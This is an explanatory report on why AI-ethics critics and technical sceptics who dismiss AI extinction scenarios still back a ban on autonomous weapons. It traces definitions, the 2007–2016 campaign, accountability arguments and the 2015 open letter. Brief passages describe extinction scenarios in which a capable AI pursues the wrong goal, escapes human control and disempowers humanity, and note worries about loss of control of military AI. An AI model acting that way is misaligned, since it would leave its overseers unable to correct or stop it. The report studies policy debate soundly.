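# Why critics who dismiss AI extinction scenarios support a ban on autonomous weapons

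## The question and the background it needs

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that launched its campaign in 2013, wants a treaty against them. States have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but have yet to start negotiating a treaty. Opposition from the United States and Russia kept a November 2026 conference from agreeing a mandate for negotiations, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

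Some AI researchers and philosophers have warned of extinction scenarios, in which AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. Many scholars who study the harms of AI dismiss these scenarios as speculation, and a good number of those scholars support the campaign against autonomous weapons. Joy Buolamwini, known for her research on bias in facial recognition, holds both positions.

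Dismissing AI extinction scenarios while supporting a ban on autonomous weapons seems inconsistent. Campaigners began asking for a ban when the weapons they had in mind were still a forecast, and fiction later helped their case. The best-known picture of the danger comes from *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film about swarms of tiny killer drones. If extinction scenarios should be dismissed because they are forecasts dramatized in film, it is not obvious why another such forecast should justify a treaty.

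In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns on both extinction risk and autonomous weapons, published an open letter calling for a ban on such weapons. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* noted that the signatories included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning who had earlier told the article's writer that fears of an AI apocalypse were largely irrelevant and bad for the field. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, includes a speaker who combines similar views in a single train of thought, rejecting any analogy between AI and nuclear weapons but finding AI scary, especially in military hands.

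These critics must see some difference between the two harms. Identifying that difference would explain why they hold both positions, which is a separate question from whether they are right to.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, describes the mechanism in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A person activates the weapon. Its sensors then measure heat, movement, shape, weight or a radar signal, and when the readings match a general "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of vehicle, the weapon strikes. The user does not choose the specific target and probably will not know when or where the weapon will strike. A mousetrap works the same way, closing on whatever treads on the plate after someone has set it and left.

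A weapon can fit this description without using AI. The ICRC's examples of unsophisticated autonomous weapons include landmines and some of the guns that ships use to shoot down incoming missiles. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has campaigned for a ban, compares sophisticated autonomous weapons to a chess program. The programmers write the program and start it, but they do not choose its moves, which depend on positions nobody foresaw.

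The working definition in Geneva is close to this. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the CCW's group of governmental experts (GGE on LAWS), covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still meets the definition if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. By August 2026 the ICRC had called the definition in the group's draft report workable but objected that the draft did not prohibit weapons that target people directly (*Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026).

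Remotely piloted drones differ from autonomous weapons, although newspapers often confuse the two. A drone's operator may be a continent away but still picks the target and pulls the trigger. *Killer Robots* (2021), a booklet from PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that co-founded the campaign, addresses this misunderstanding first. Even a drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not an autonomous weapon if a person decides what it attacks.

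Targeting support systems are software that proposes or ranks targets for people to approve. Stop Killer Robots' *Frequently asked questions* gives Israel's Gospel and Lavender and the American Project Maven as examples, and says that they are not weapons and would fall outside the treaty. The coalition still worries about them because people under time pressure tend to trust what the machine recommends. Someone who approves every recommendation has very little control over the decision. Outsiders also have trouble checking how much a given system does by itself, so the distinction between these systems and autonomous weapons is harder to apply in a war than to define.

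Two people who both support a "ban" may want different treaties. Stop Killer Robots now calls for prohibiting weapons that target people and weapons that nobody can use with meaningful human control, and for regulating the rest. Meaningful human control is the campaigners' standard that a person must understand and decide each use of force. People have disputed its exact content since a British non-profit coined the phrase in 2013. The 2015 letter called for a ban only on "offensive" weapons. Russell excludes antimissile systems, arguing that they do not target humans.

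### Two groups that reject extinction scenarios

AI ethics critics are scholars and advocates who study bias, labour, surveillance and corporate power in AI, and who reject or play down extinction scenarios. Much of their case is that attention, talent and money spent on unlikely future catastrophes are lost to people whom AI systems harm now, many of them already marginalised. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) calls this the distraction argument. The critics also doubt the premise of extinction scenarios. When a 2023 open letter called for a pause in AI development, four researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, objected to its talk of "imagined 'powerful digital minds'" (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*).

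Technical sceptics are AI researchers outside the AI ethics field who reject extinction scenarios because of what they believe about the machines. LeCun is the standard example. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that LeCun puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at effectively zero. LeCun ran AI research at Facebook when he signed the weapons letter, so a general suspicion of technology companies probably doesn't explain his views. An explanation that fits the ethics critics may not fit him, so this report treats the two groups separately.

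Field surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning. Those who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could always switch them off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. They were also less familiar with the safety literature. The sample is limited because only about one in ten of those invited replied, and most of its safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. None of the nine statements in the survey concerned weapons, so it cannot show how many people who doubt catastrophe would also favour a ban.

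Neither group is unanimous. In the survey, 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so some respondents must have agreed with both. Bengio dismissed the worry in 2015 but is now among the most prominent people raising it. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to classify 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety by how they treat the other field. About 95% did not engage with it substantially, and 32 papers set out to discredit it. The two fields quarrel more in public than in their papers, and most AI ethics papers are not evidence of any opinion about extinction. Roytburg and Miller also found that about half of the authors with two or more papers in their sample had written work that matched keywords from both fields.

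Opinion on autonomous weapons is also divided. In *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*, Galliott (2015) says he supported the campaign for a ban early on and then turned against it. The puzzle concerns named people who both dismiss extinction scenarios and support a ban, and others in their departments may not share these views.

### Two meanings of "killer robots"

Some of the apparent contradiction arises because "killer robots" has two meanings. It can mean machines that rise up against humanity of their own accord, an idea that critics mock and that the British computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt dismissed as Hollywood fantasy. It can also mean weapons that people build, buy and deploy. A critic can consistently dismiss the idea of a robot uprising and campaign against these weapons.

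Campaigners have long distinguished autonomous weapons from Terminator scenarios. In Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009), the Sheffield roboticist Noel Sharkey said the danger was people giving "dumb" machines the capacity to kill, rather than super-intelligent Terminators taking over the world. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, told reporters in a talk that "We are not talking about Terminator" but about "much simpler technologies" (Intagliata, *Should Robots Have a License to Kill?*). Russell complains that press pictures of the Terminator lead readers to think the weapons are science fiction, or that the problem is a computer network that becomes conscious and starts hating people.

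In the film version of an extinction scenario, the machine is conscious and vengeful. The version that safety researchers defend requires only a very capable system that pursues the wrong goal and that nobody can stop. Such a system need not be conscious or hate anyone. Russell says the malicious network was never a real problem, but he has also written seriously about the danger of losing control of advanced AI. Ridiculing the film version does not refute the more careful one, so critics who reject both must have some further reason.

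### Four candidate explanations

One possibility is that critics look for a human deployer, meaning an identifiable person, army, state or company that chooses to use a system and can be held responsible. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that co-author Timnit Gebru founded, comes close to stating this as a principle when it traces harm to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". A general who launches a swarm fits that description much better than a machine that has escaped its makers' control. If this is the reason, critics should talk mostly about responsibility, object about as strongly to targeting support systems, which also have deployers, and take a catastrophe scenario more seriously when it begins with a company's reckless decision. However, campaigners oppose autonomous weapons partly because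 a deployer could hide behind them. "Suddenly everything becomes an accident," the political scientist Heather Roff told Popular Science. The explanation must therefore be that critics want a human to remain responsible, even though that person may be hard to identify in practice.

Perhaps these critics are persuaded by a concrete mechanism, meaning a causal path to harm whose steps people can name and check, and which relies mostly on existing components. Russell describes such a path for autonomous weapons. The weapon needs a mobile platform, and quadcopters were on sale. It needs to perceive its surroundings, and self-driving cars could already track pedestrians. It also needs to make tactical decisions, as programs already did in video games, and to carry something lethal. By his account, all of these parts existed by 2015, and the finished weapon would not have to be very good, since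 an army could send three where one might fail. If this explanation is right, support for a ban should grow as the parts appear, and doubts about extinction should soften if researchers demonstrate the steps of an extinction scenario one at a time.

The third candidate is military precedent, in both hardware and law. Armies had automatic weapons of this general kind long before the campaign. The Conversation's *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots* lists Patriot, Phalanx and C-RAM, all defensive systems. Governments had also banned some weapons before they were widely used. The ICRC cites certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in the 1990s. Extinction scenarios have no comparable history. If precedent moves the critics, they should borrow the vocabulary of landmines and the Geneva Conventions, accept a pre-emptive ban without waiting for casualties, and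 lose interest when a danger does not look like a weapon. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) criticizes ethicists of military AI along these lines, for concentrating on physical weapons and paying too little attention to loss of control.

The last possible explanation is that autonomous weapons can do harm without being very capable, so a low opinion of AI is a reason to worry about them. Mark Bishop, an AI expert on the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, writes in *AI* that autonomous weapons worry him because current AI is unlike human intelligence. He argues that badly designed systems facing each other could escalate a crisis through what he calls "artificial stupidity", and he accepts that AI may threaten humanity's existence without becoming cleverer than people. If this explains the pattern, the researchers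 least impressed by AI should be among those most worried about the weapons, and they should cite blunders, such as a machine mistaking an armed shepherd for a soldier. Their opposition should also weaken as the machines improve, whereas someone who holds, as PAX does, that a machine should never decide over life and death would have no reason to drop their opposition.

More than one of these explanations may be true of the same critic. A statement that autonomous weapons are "real" while extinction is "science fiction" fits nearly all of them, so it is weak evidence for any one. The useful cases are those where the explanations lead to different predictions, and many of these cases depend on when the critic spoke.

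### Why the dates matter

Sharkey told a House of Lords committee that he began warning the public about autonomous weapons in 2007. Five years later he wrote that every armed robot in use still had a person in the loop. In October 2013 Human Rights Watch (2013) wrote that technology would soon make fully autonomous weapons possible. Russell cites a 2021 UN document that reported the use of Turkish-made Kargu drones in Libya in 2020. That use came too late to have influenced the people who signed the 2015 letter, but it could have influenced a critic who first spoke up in 2023.

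Whether autonomous weapons have been used depends on the definition. The ICRC's definition includes mines, which have killed people for generations, so the campaign came before reported use only if the term is limited to newer, mobile weapons that can search for people. Observers disagree about whether those have been used. Russell treats the Libyan case as established, while Stop Killer Robots, on a page it wrote after November 2023, still said there were no verified reports of weapons choosing and attacking targets without human approval.

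The date also matters for remarks about extinction. A researcher who called the idea absurd in 2015 was responding to the AI of that time and may no longer hold that opinion.

People's expectations about autonomous weapons matter as much as the weapons that existed. Russell recalls that, around 2015, Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel peace laureates were saying that autonomous weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years, while his robotics colleagues said 18 months at most. A supporter of a ban who believed the roboticists was reacting to a weapon almost ready to build, but one who believed the laureates was asking governments to act on a danger perhaps a generation away, which critics of extinction scenarios often say governments should not do.

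## 2007 to 2016: a ban is demanded before the weapons exist

### The first warnings

In *Automated Killers and the Computing Profession*, Noel Sharkey (2007) told other computer scientists that armies had turned their research to making killing machines, which he called "not terminator-style science fiction but grim reality". His evidence was that South Korea and Israel had deployed armed robot border guards, and that robots were an integral part of Future Combat Systems, a US Army project whose cost he put above $230 billion. His description overstated the evidence. In 2007 he could cite armed robots and plans to let robots fire on their own, but no army that had deployed armed robots that did so. The Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems in 2009, and by Sharkey's own account every armed robot in use in 2012 still had a person in the loop.

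Two years later he still described the problem as both present and future. He told Times Higher Education that armed autonomous robots were "the next thing that is coming", but also that the danger was "here today rather than in some distant future". Both remarks can be true if by "danger" he meant the military's plans, which he had spent six months reading, and its willingness to trust machines that could not do the job.

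Robert Sparrow, a philosopher in Melbourne, gave almost the opposite account in *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007). He wrote that armed forces around the world were already using autonomous weapon systems, and he counted cruise missiles and torpedoes among them. He also described American munitions that made more of the choices themselves. The BAT homed in on tanks by their sound. LOCAAS, which was still in development, would search an area of 33 square miles, identify a military target such as a missile battery, and pick one of three warhead settings. These weapons troubled Sparrow no more than other long-range weapons did. He objected to later robots that would learn from experience and act on something like beliefs and desires, and he noted that several well-known writers expected machines to exceed human abilities before the end of the century.

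In September 2009 the two men founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosopher Peter Asaro. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) cites "the rapid pace of development of military robotics", a phrase that leaves open whether any finished weapon existed. It asks governments to start discussing arms control, including possible bans on armed autonomous machines, robot weapons in space, and nuclear weapons on any unmanned system.

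A year later, most of the participants at an expert workshop in Berlin endorsed a longer text. Among them was Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies how people work with machines. The signatories hoped arms control would keep people from losing control of security and war, a nightmare they described as "so often foretold". Someone warning about extinction might have said the same, although the two fears differ. The Berlin signatories feared that people would surrender control to weapons, whereas in an extinction scenario the system escapes from people who are trying to control it. The fears are still similar enough to show that these campaigners did not object to large, frightening forecasts in general.

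Human Rights Watch was the most open about the fact that the weapons did not yet exist. Announcing *Losing Humanity*, the 50-page report it wrote with a Harvard Law School clinic, Human Rights Watch (2012) referred to "future weapons" and asked governments to ban them pre-emptively. When the campaign launched the following April, Human Rights Watch (2013) said a ban had to come before "investments, technological momentum, and new military doctrine make it impossible to stop". On this reasoning, governments should act before the weapons exist because they find it easier to give up something they have not yet bought.

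Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records that in May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, called for national moratoria, and that in November 117 states agreed to hold a CCW meeting of experts in May 2014. ICRAC's members decided that governments had heard their call for a discussion. Sauer's *ICRAC's new mission statement* (2014) reports that in July 2014 they asked instead for a binding treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons "in all circumstances".

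These early calls for a ban were connected. A case study in the REF, Britain's assessment of university research, credits Sharkey's work with leading to ICRAC and with providing key evidence for a report that Human Rights Watch commissioned (*Shaping international policy and stimulating international public debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems*). Universities write these case studies to win funding, so this one may overstate his influence. Still, ICRAC's founders went on to help found the campaign, and a few people supplied much of the argument that later supporters adopted.

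### The arguments for a ban

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) brought together three arguments against autonomous weapons: robots cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters, they cannot judge whether an attack is proportionate, and they leave nobody accountable when an attack goes wrong. One of his examples, an Israeli loitering munition called the Harpy, can illustrate all three. It flies over an area until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database, and dives into the radar if it is not a friendly one. Sharkey pointed out that the Harpy cannot distinguish a radar at an anti-aircraft site from one that somebody has put on top of a school. If an army launched one over a town where the only hostile signal came from a school roof, the Harpy would dive into the school.

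The laws of war allow attacks on fighters and military objects but forbid attacks on civilians, a rule called distinction. The weapon in the example matches a radar signal and does not detect the people downstairs. Sharkey doubted that better sensors would help much. Cameras and lasers may show that the figures in the playground are human but not much more, and British teenagers were already defeating surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. A programmer would also need a definition of "civilian" precise enough to code, and the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. A soldier who saw satchels and a football would understand what the building was, but Sharkey suspected that computers might never have that kind of common sense on a battlefield.

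He believed AI was 50 years from telling friend from foe reliably, according to The Engineer's *The art of war*. A Scientific American article on his views gave the example that computers could not pick a cow out of a barnyard scene. Image-recognition software now learns categories from examples, without written definitions, and has been able to pick out a cow for years. Working out that a man with a rifle is a shepherd, or that a wounded soldier is trying to surrender, is harder because it depends on what people intend.

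Even if the weapon could identify the school, the radar may still be a lawful target because it guides missiles at aircraft. Someone would then have to judge proportionality by weighing the expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage. Sharkey separated an easy version of this problem from a hard one. In the easy version, somebody has already decided to attack, and software helps choose the munition that will do the least damage around the target. The US military had such a program, called bugsplat. In Sharkey's example, using a different bomb near a school of 200 children might kill 50 of them instead of all of them.

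The hard question is whether to attack at all. If destroying one radar might kill fifty children, whether that is excessive depends on how much the radar matters that week, whether pilots could fly around it, and whether the strike would turn the town against the attacking army. Sharkey called this a qualitative and subjective decision that commanders must make using experience and a sense of the situation. There is no agreed way to weigh a radar against children's lives, so engineers have no correct answer to test the software against. This part of the argument does not depend much on the state of AI in 2012.

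Finally, suppose the weapon dives and kills the children. The officer who launched it did not choose the school. The programmers had never heard of the town, the manufacturer may have warned about such errors in the manual, and senior officials approved the purchase years earlier. Somebody may even claim that the enemy tampered with the weapon. Sharkey worried that with so many people who might be responsible, it would be hard to decide who was accountable, and that without accountability more civilians would be in danger.

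Sparrow had made a stronger claim, that in some cases no candidate would deserve the blame. He starts from the premise that armies owe it even to enemy soldiers that some person can answer for the decision to kill them. Killing them without such a person, he argues, treats them like vermin. His example is a weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms and are trying to surrender. He considers the possible culprits one at a time.

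Sparrow argues that programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But buyers who were told about a limitation accepted the risk, and a weapon that learns from experience may act in ways its programmers could neither predict nor control. He compares blaming the programmers for those acts to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer is a stronger candidate, because armies already hold officers responsible when artillery shells land off target. But a gun crew chooses where to aim its shells. The more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less the officer controls what happens, and the less fair it is to punish the officer for it. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer in a way that would move people, and Sparrow believed no machine ever would. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to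 the officer who takes the blame, so armies should not deploy them. He compares the weapons most closely to child soldiers, whom their commanders do not fully control and whom nobody can properly hold responsible.

By Sparrow's reasoning, the officer who launched a Harpy at the school is responsible, because the Harpy is similar enough to artillery. His argument applies instead to the Harpy's more intelligent successors. Sharkey's argument about distinction weakens as machines get better at recognising people, while Sparrow's gets stronger as they act more independently. Both men helped found the same committee and made the same demand, but they had opposite expectations about AI, so a low opinion of AI can explain Sharkey's position but not Sparrow's.

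Other philosophers thought Sparrow had been too quick to rule out holding the officer responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree that someone must be responsible and propose that a sufficiently senior person could accept the blame in advance, which they call "blank check" responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, divides responsibility along the chain of command, since armies already have a system for doing so. The first proposal answers half of Sparrow's objection, because a general who volunteers for the blame can hardly call it unfair. But Sparrow also thought that grieving relatives are entitled to learn the reasons for a death, and a general who accepted the blame in advance cannot give them those reasons.

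The lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman were less concerned about accountability. In a passage Sharkey quotes, they say that putting individuals on trial after the event is only one of many ways to enforce the laws of war, and that insisting on it could block machines that would reduce harm to civilians. Sharkey replied that using a weapon without a clear chain of accountability "is not a moral option".

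Sparrow doubted that keeping a person in charge of each shot would solve the problem. The manager of Future Combat Systems assured him that a person would stay in charge, but Sparrow expected this to be temporary. Combat was speeding up, enemies would attack the radio links, and once one country could do without human approval, the rest would have a powerful incentive to follow. He also saw that approval might not be enough, because if software wrongly marks an icon on a pilot's screen as hostile, it is unclear how far the pilot who fires is to blame. Targeting support systems raise this same problem, so Sparrow's concern in 2007 already extended beyond machines acting alone.

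### Arkin's objection and the "ethical" robot

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who did research for the US Army, thought robots might obey the law better than soldiers do. A survey of the battlefield ethics of American troops in Iraq had disturbed him. Soldiers commit crimes out of anger, fear and revenge, which a robot would not feel. In the example of the school, a frightened crew under missile fire might destroy the building to save themselves, whereas a commander could accept losing a robot that held back and was shot down.

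*Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008) quotes an early report in which Arkin aimed for robots that "outperform human soldiers in their ethical capacity" but admitted that "daunting problems" remained. One was turning the laws of war into a form that a machine could reason with in real time.

The objection seriously weakens the argument about distinction. Soldiers also mistake civilians for fighters. If a weapon made that mistake less often, someone who cared only about civilian lives should prefer the weapon, even if it understood the scene poorly.

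Sharkey's reply was mostly about what Arkin's software could do. It was a "back-end" system that would apply rules to information from other systems, which nobody had yet built. It had no sensors of its own and could not distinguish between "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank". He criticized Arkin's vocabulary more harshly. Arkin's design represented guilt as a single number, V_guilt, which goes up each time the machine commits what a human has told it is a violation. When the number reaches a fixed maximum, the machine may no longer fire. Sharkey observed that a thermostat works the same way, cutting off the heat at a set temperature, and that nobody thinks a thermostat is ethical. If Arkin had called the variable a "weapons disabler", readers would not have imagined a remorseful robot.

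Sharkey called this habit "wishful mnemonics", a term the computer scientist Drew McDermott had used decades earlier to criticize naming part of a program after what its author hopes it will do. To address crimes by soldiers, Sharkey recommended better training and closer monitoring.

This is enough to reject the prototype, but it does not show that nobody could ever build the machine Arkin wanted, and Sharkey conceded in a footnote that some unforeseen development might change his mind. In Scientific American he proposed banning the weapons until they could comply with the laws of war, but by 2012 he wanted a total ban on developing them. The ICRAC statement he co-signed in 2009 had already stated a principle that no improvement in software could satisfy: "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people".

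Sharkey could consistently dismiss Arkin's lawful robot as conjecture while asking governments to act on a harmful robot that did not exist either, because the harmful one is much easier to build. A weapon can do harm by firing at the wrong people, without the ability to choose targets correctly that Arkin's robot would need.

Sharkey also told Times Higher Education that the military had "a strange view of AI based on science fiction". He gave examples in his 2012 paper. Gordon Johnson, a Pentagon official, had praised robots because they do not get hungry or afraid and do not forget their orders, and Sharkey pointed out that the same is true of his washing machine. In the 1990s the roboticist Mark Tilden tested a many-legged robot that cleared mines by stamping on them, losing a leg each time. A colonel who was watching stopped the test because he found it inhumane.

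Sharkey's objection to fiction was that it made people trust machines too much. He is the clearest early example of someone who wanted a ban because he had a low opinion of AI. Someone with that opinion would also see a machine clever enough to overpower humanity as part of the myth. Whether or not he was right about AI, he could consistently support a ban and dismiss Terminators, as he did in 2009.

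### Mines, ship guns and blinding lasers

Campaigners could point to older weapons that worked without a person choosing each target, and to treaties that had banned some of them. In 2012 Sharkey found the most promising precedent in the work of non-governmental organisations against mines and cluster munitions. By his count, 133 countries signed the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines and 107 adopted the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China signed neither, but he wrote that there had been little substantial use of these weapons since. Sparrow also drew a moral connection between mines and autonomous weapons. He thought mines are wrong partly because whoever lays one takes no responsibility for deciding whom it will kill.

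Other precedents complicated the case for a ban. Warships had automatic guns for shooting down missiles, and few governments would give those up. The 2010 Berlin text allowed exceptions where automation "has long been customary" or where it was needed to protect people from immediate threats. The Harpy was harder to exempt because it searches for its targets. It fits the definition of an autonomous weapon well enough that a strict reader could say the campaign began after the weapons existed. Sharkey responded by aiming his ban at "free-ranging robots" that target people, and by treating the Harpy's database of radar signals as a weak form of discrimination that would not satisfy the law.

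States banned mines and cluster munitions only after these weapons had killed large numbers of people. Campaigners cited blinding lasers as a precedent for an early ban. States agreed a protocol against them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 1995, and it came into force in 1998. Toby Walsh noted in The Conversation in 2015 that China and the United States had both developed such lasers by the time of the ban, but that nobody was using them in Syria or on any other battlefield.

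The comparison with the ban on blinding lasers is a good one in some respects. That ban came out of the same Geneva forum and covered a weapon that engineers could already make but armies had not yet used widely. States gave the weapon up largely because of what it would do to people. The ban is a counterexample to the claim that governments never regulate a weapon in advance.

But blinding lasers were easy to define. The protocol covers lasers designed to blind people permanently and leaves alone other military lasers, such as rangefinders. Autonomy is harder to define because it is a way of operating a weapon, and a software update might let a drone that needed a pilot fly without one. Sharkey saw a similar problem with the international law that requires states to review new weapons. A robot that finds people is not a weapon until somebody arms it, and arming it may be a simple last step.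 The Predator was a surveillance aircraft until the US military fitted it with missiles in 2001. By the time lawyers had a weapon to review, the expensive development work would already be done.

The military stakes also differ. An army without blinding lasers has plenty of other ways to win a battle. But if Sparrow was right about the speed of combat and the weakness of radio links, an army without autonomous weapons might lose to one that had them. States facing that risk would have much more reason to refuse a treaty or cheat on it.

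The lasers already existed when they were banned. The ban was "pre-emptive" because it came before wide use, and a diplomat who doubted the danger could ask to see the device. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could similarly point to a Harpy or an armed sentry, and to a plan to go further. People warning about extinction had no comparable object to show in 2015.

### The 2015 open letter

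Until 2015 the campaign consisted mainly of human rights organisations and a small number of academics. More than 270 experts had backed a statement by ICRAC in 2013, according to a book excerpted by Taylor & Francis. On 28 July 2015 Stuart Russell and Walsh presented an open letter at the main international AI conference, in Buenos Aires. The next day, Tegmark (2015) announced in *Open letter on AI weapons* that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people had signed it. The copy that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) circulated gives a later count of 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others.

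The signatories predicted that AI would make autonomous weapons feasible, "practically if not legally", within "years, not decades". Their example was an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them. They excluded cruise missiles and piloted drones, so most of the weapons Sparrow listed as already in service fall outside their definition.

They argued mainly that the weapons would spread. If one major power pushed ahead with them, others would follow, and an arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no rare or expensive materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Terrorists, dictators and warlords would then get them on the black market and find them ideal for assassinations or for killing members of one ethnic group.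 Sharkey had made much the same point in a 2008 speech to defence specialists, saying that falling prices and ready-made parts would let amateurs build such weapons without much skill (Times Higher Education). FLI's film *Slaughterbots* later dramatised the idea.

In the letter's scenario, the weapons are dangerous because they do what a human warlord wants, and no machine disobeys its owner. This fits the explanation that critics look for a human deployer. It also fits the explanation that they look for a concrete mechanism, since each step in the scenario is familiar from the history of small arms.

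A weakness in this argument is that a treaty would bind states, but not the terrorists and warlords expected to end up with the weapons. The signatories seem to have assumed that the black market would get its weapons from military factories, as it gets its Kalashnikovs, so closing the factories would cut off the supply. But when Walsh defended the letter, he wrote that the technology for swarms of armed quadcopters was "practically on the shelves of hardware stores". If that was true, a determined amateur could still get most of what he needed under a ban on military production.

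The letter also seems to conflict with older arguments. Sharkey said that machines could not tell a civilian from a fighter, while the signatories said that machines would be ideal for picking out an ethnic group. Both may be true, because a warlord carrying out a massacre can accept a weapon that kills many people by mistake, and a lawful army cannot. The letter omits the three legal arguments, which Asaro brought back about a week later in *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*. He likened the letter to the 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned about nuclear weapons. They wrote ten years after Hiroshima, while the AI researchers wrote before any comparable event.

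An early list of signatories, printed in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons*, includes people who disagreed sharply about extinction. Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn had helped found FLI in 2014 to steer technology away from extreme, large-scale risks, and Tallinn had also co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Yann LeCun signed too, though he had earlier dismissed fears of an apocalypse. So did Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Both are known as doubters, but they are less safe examples than LeCun because neither their reputations nor their signatures show what they thought about extinction that July.

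| Signatory | Position in July 2015 | Evidence on extinction risk by that date |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Director of AI research at Facebook | Had told a journalist that apocalypse fears were largely irrelevant |
| Oren Etzioni | Head of the Allen Institute for AI | The signature shows nothing either way |
| Noam Chomsky | Linguist at MIT | The signature shows nothing either way |
| Max Tegmark | Physicist at MIT | Co-founded FLI in 2014 |
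| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder of Skype | Co-founded FLI and a Cambridge centre on existential risk |

The letter was easy for both camps to sign because it contains nothing about superintelligence or machines escaping control. LeCun could endorse every line without conceding anything to Tegmark about extinction. Walsh said the call for a ban was "independent of whether robots ever gain sentience".

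The letter's signatories also gave a reason that has little to do with victims. They said that most AI researchers did not want others to "tarnish their field" by building weapons, because a public backlash could deprive society of AI's benefits. LeCun and Bengio had complained that talk of an apocalypse was bad for the field. A researcher who wants to protect AI's reputation has a reason both to play down extinction and to oppose killer robots, even without a theory of how the two harms differ. This motive would fit technical sceptics with careers in AI much better than AI ethics critics, who seldom want to protect the industry's reputation.

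### The dispute about the letter

The philosopher Jai Galliott published a reply within days, and Walsh answered what he took to be its four main points. The first was that no robot can really kill without human intervention. Walsh said this was false, citing the Samsung SGR-A1, a sentry robot on the border between the two Koreas. He said it had an automatic mode in which it would identify and kill people up to four kilometres away unless they clearly raised their hands. The example is weaker than he suggested. Three years earlier, Sharkey had written that every armed robot in use kept a person in the loop. Both statements can be true only if soldiers left the automatic mode off or started using it after Sharkey wrote. A border sentry is also a defensive weapon, and a few lines later Walsh wrote that the signatories "have nothing against defensive weapons".

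Walsh said this in answer to Galliott's point that navies already had weapons of this kind, such as the Phalanx gun. He added that his case held whether or not the weapons existed. Anti-personnel mines existed before their ban, he wrote, and states had since destroyed 46 million of them. This answers Galliott well, and it also means that Walsh, unlike Human Rights Watch in 2012, did not rest his case on banning the weapons before they existed.

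Walsh summarized Galliott's third point as the claim that sentient robots are the real worry. He agreed that a Terminator "would be a very bad thing" but said that "even stupid AI" in a weapon would be very bad too. He answered the charge that UN bans are useless by citing the treaties on biological weapons, nuclear weapons in space and blinding lasers, and he argued that stigma had limited the use of chemical weapons and mines even where states had broken or never joined the bans. He also said that an arms race in autonomous weapons has to end somewhere, and that Galliott had not described where.

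Another critic, who wrote in The Conversation about refusing to sign, suspected that the letter covered only "offensive" weapons because NATO, Israel, Japan and others had spent billions on defensive systems and would not support a ban that included them. The critic also thought the letter's concern about tarnishing AI was bad history, since Alan Turing built his machine at Bletchley Park to serve military intelligence and AI was in that sense "born tarnished". In the critic's view, the letter omitted questions about distinction, proportionality and responsibility that AI researchers were well placed to work on, and the signatories were telling them to stay away. As with Arkin's similar position, the difficulty is that researchers who work on these problems may discover that they have no solution, and by then an army may already have the weapon.

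The most detailed criticism came later, in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* (2018) by Ganascia, Tessier and Powers, who shared the signatories' unease. They first criticized the signatories' definition, which was shortened from one in a 2012 US Defense Department directive. The full version covers weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention "once activated", including weapons that a human supervises and can override. Many more existing weapons meet the full definition, which blurs the line between new and old weapons. They recommended asking which functions of a weapon an army can safely automate. They also criticized the comparison with gunpowder and the atom bomb, because those greatly increased firepower and autonomy does not.

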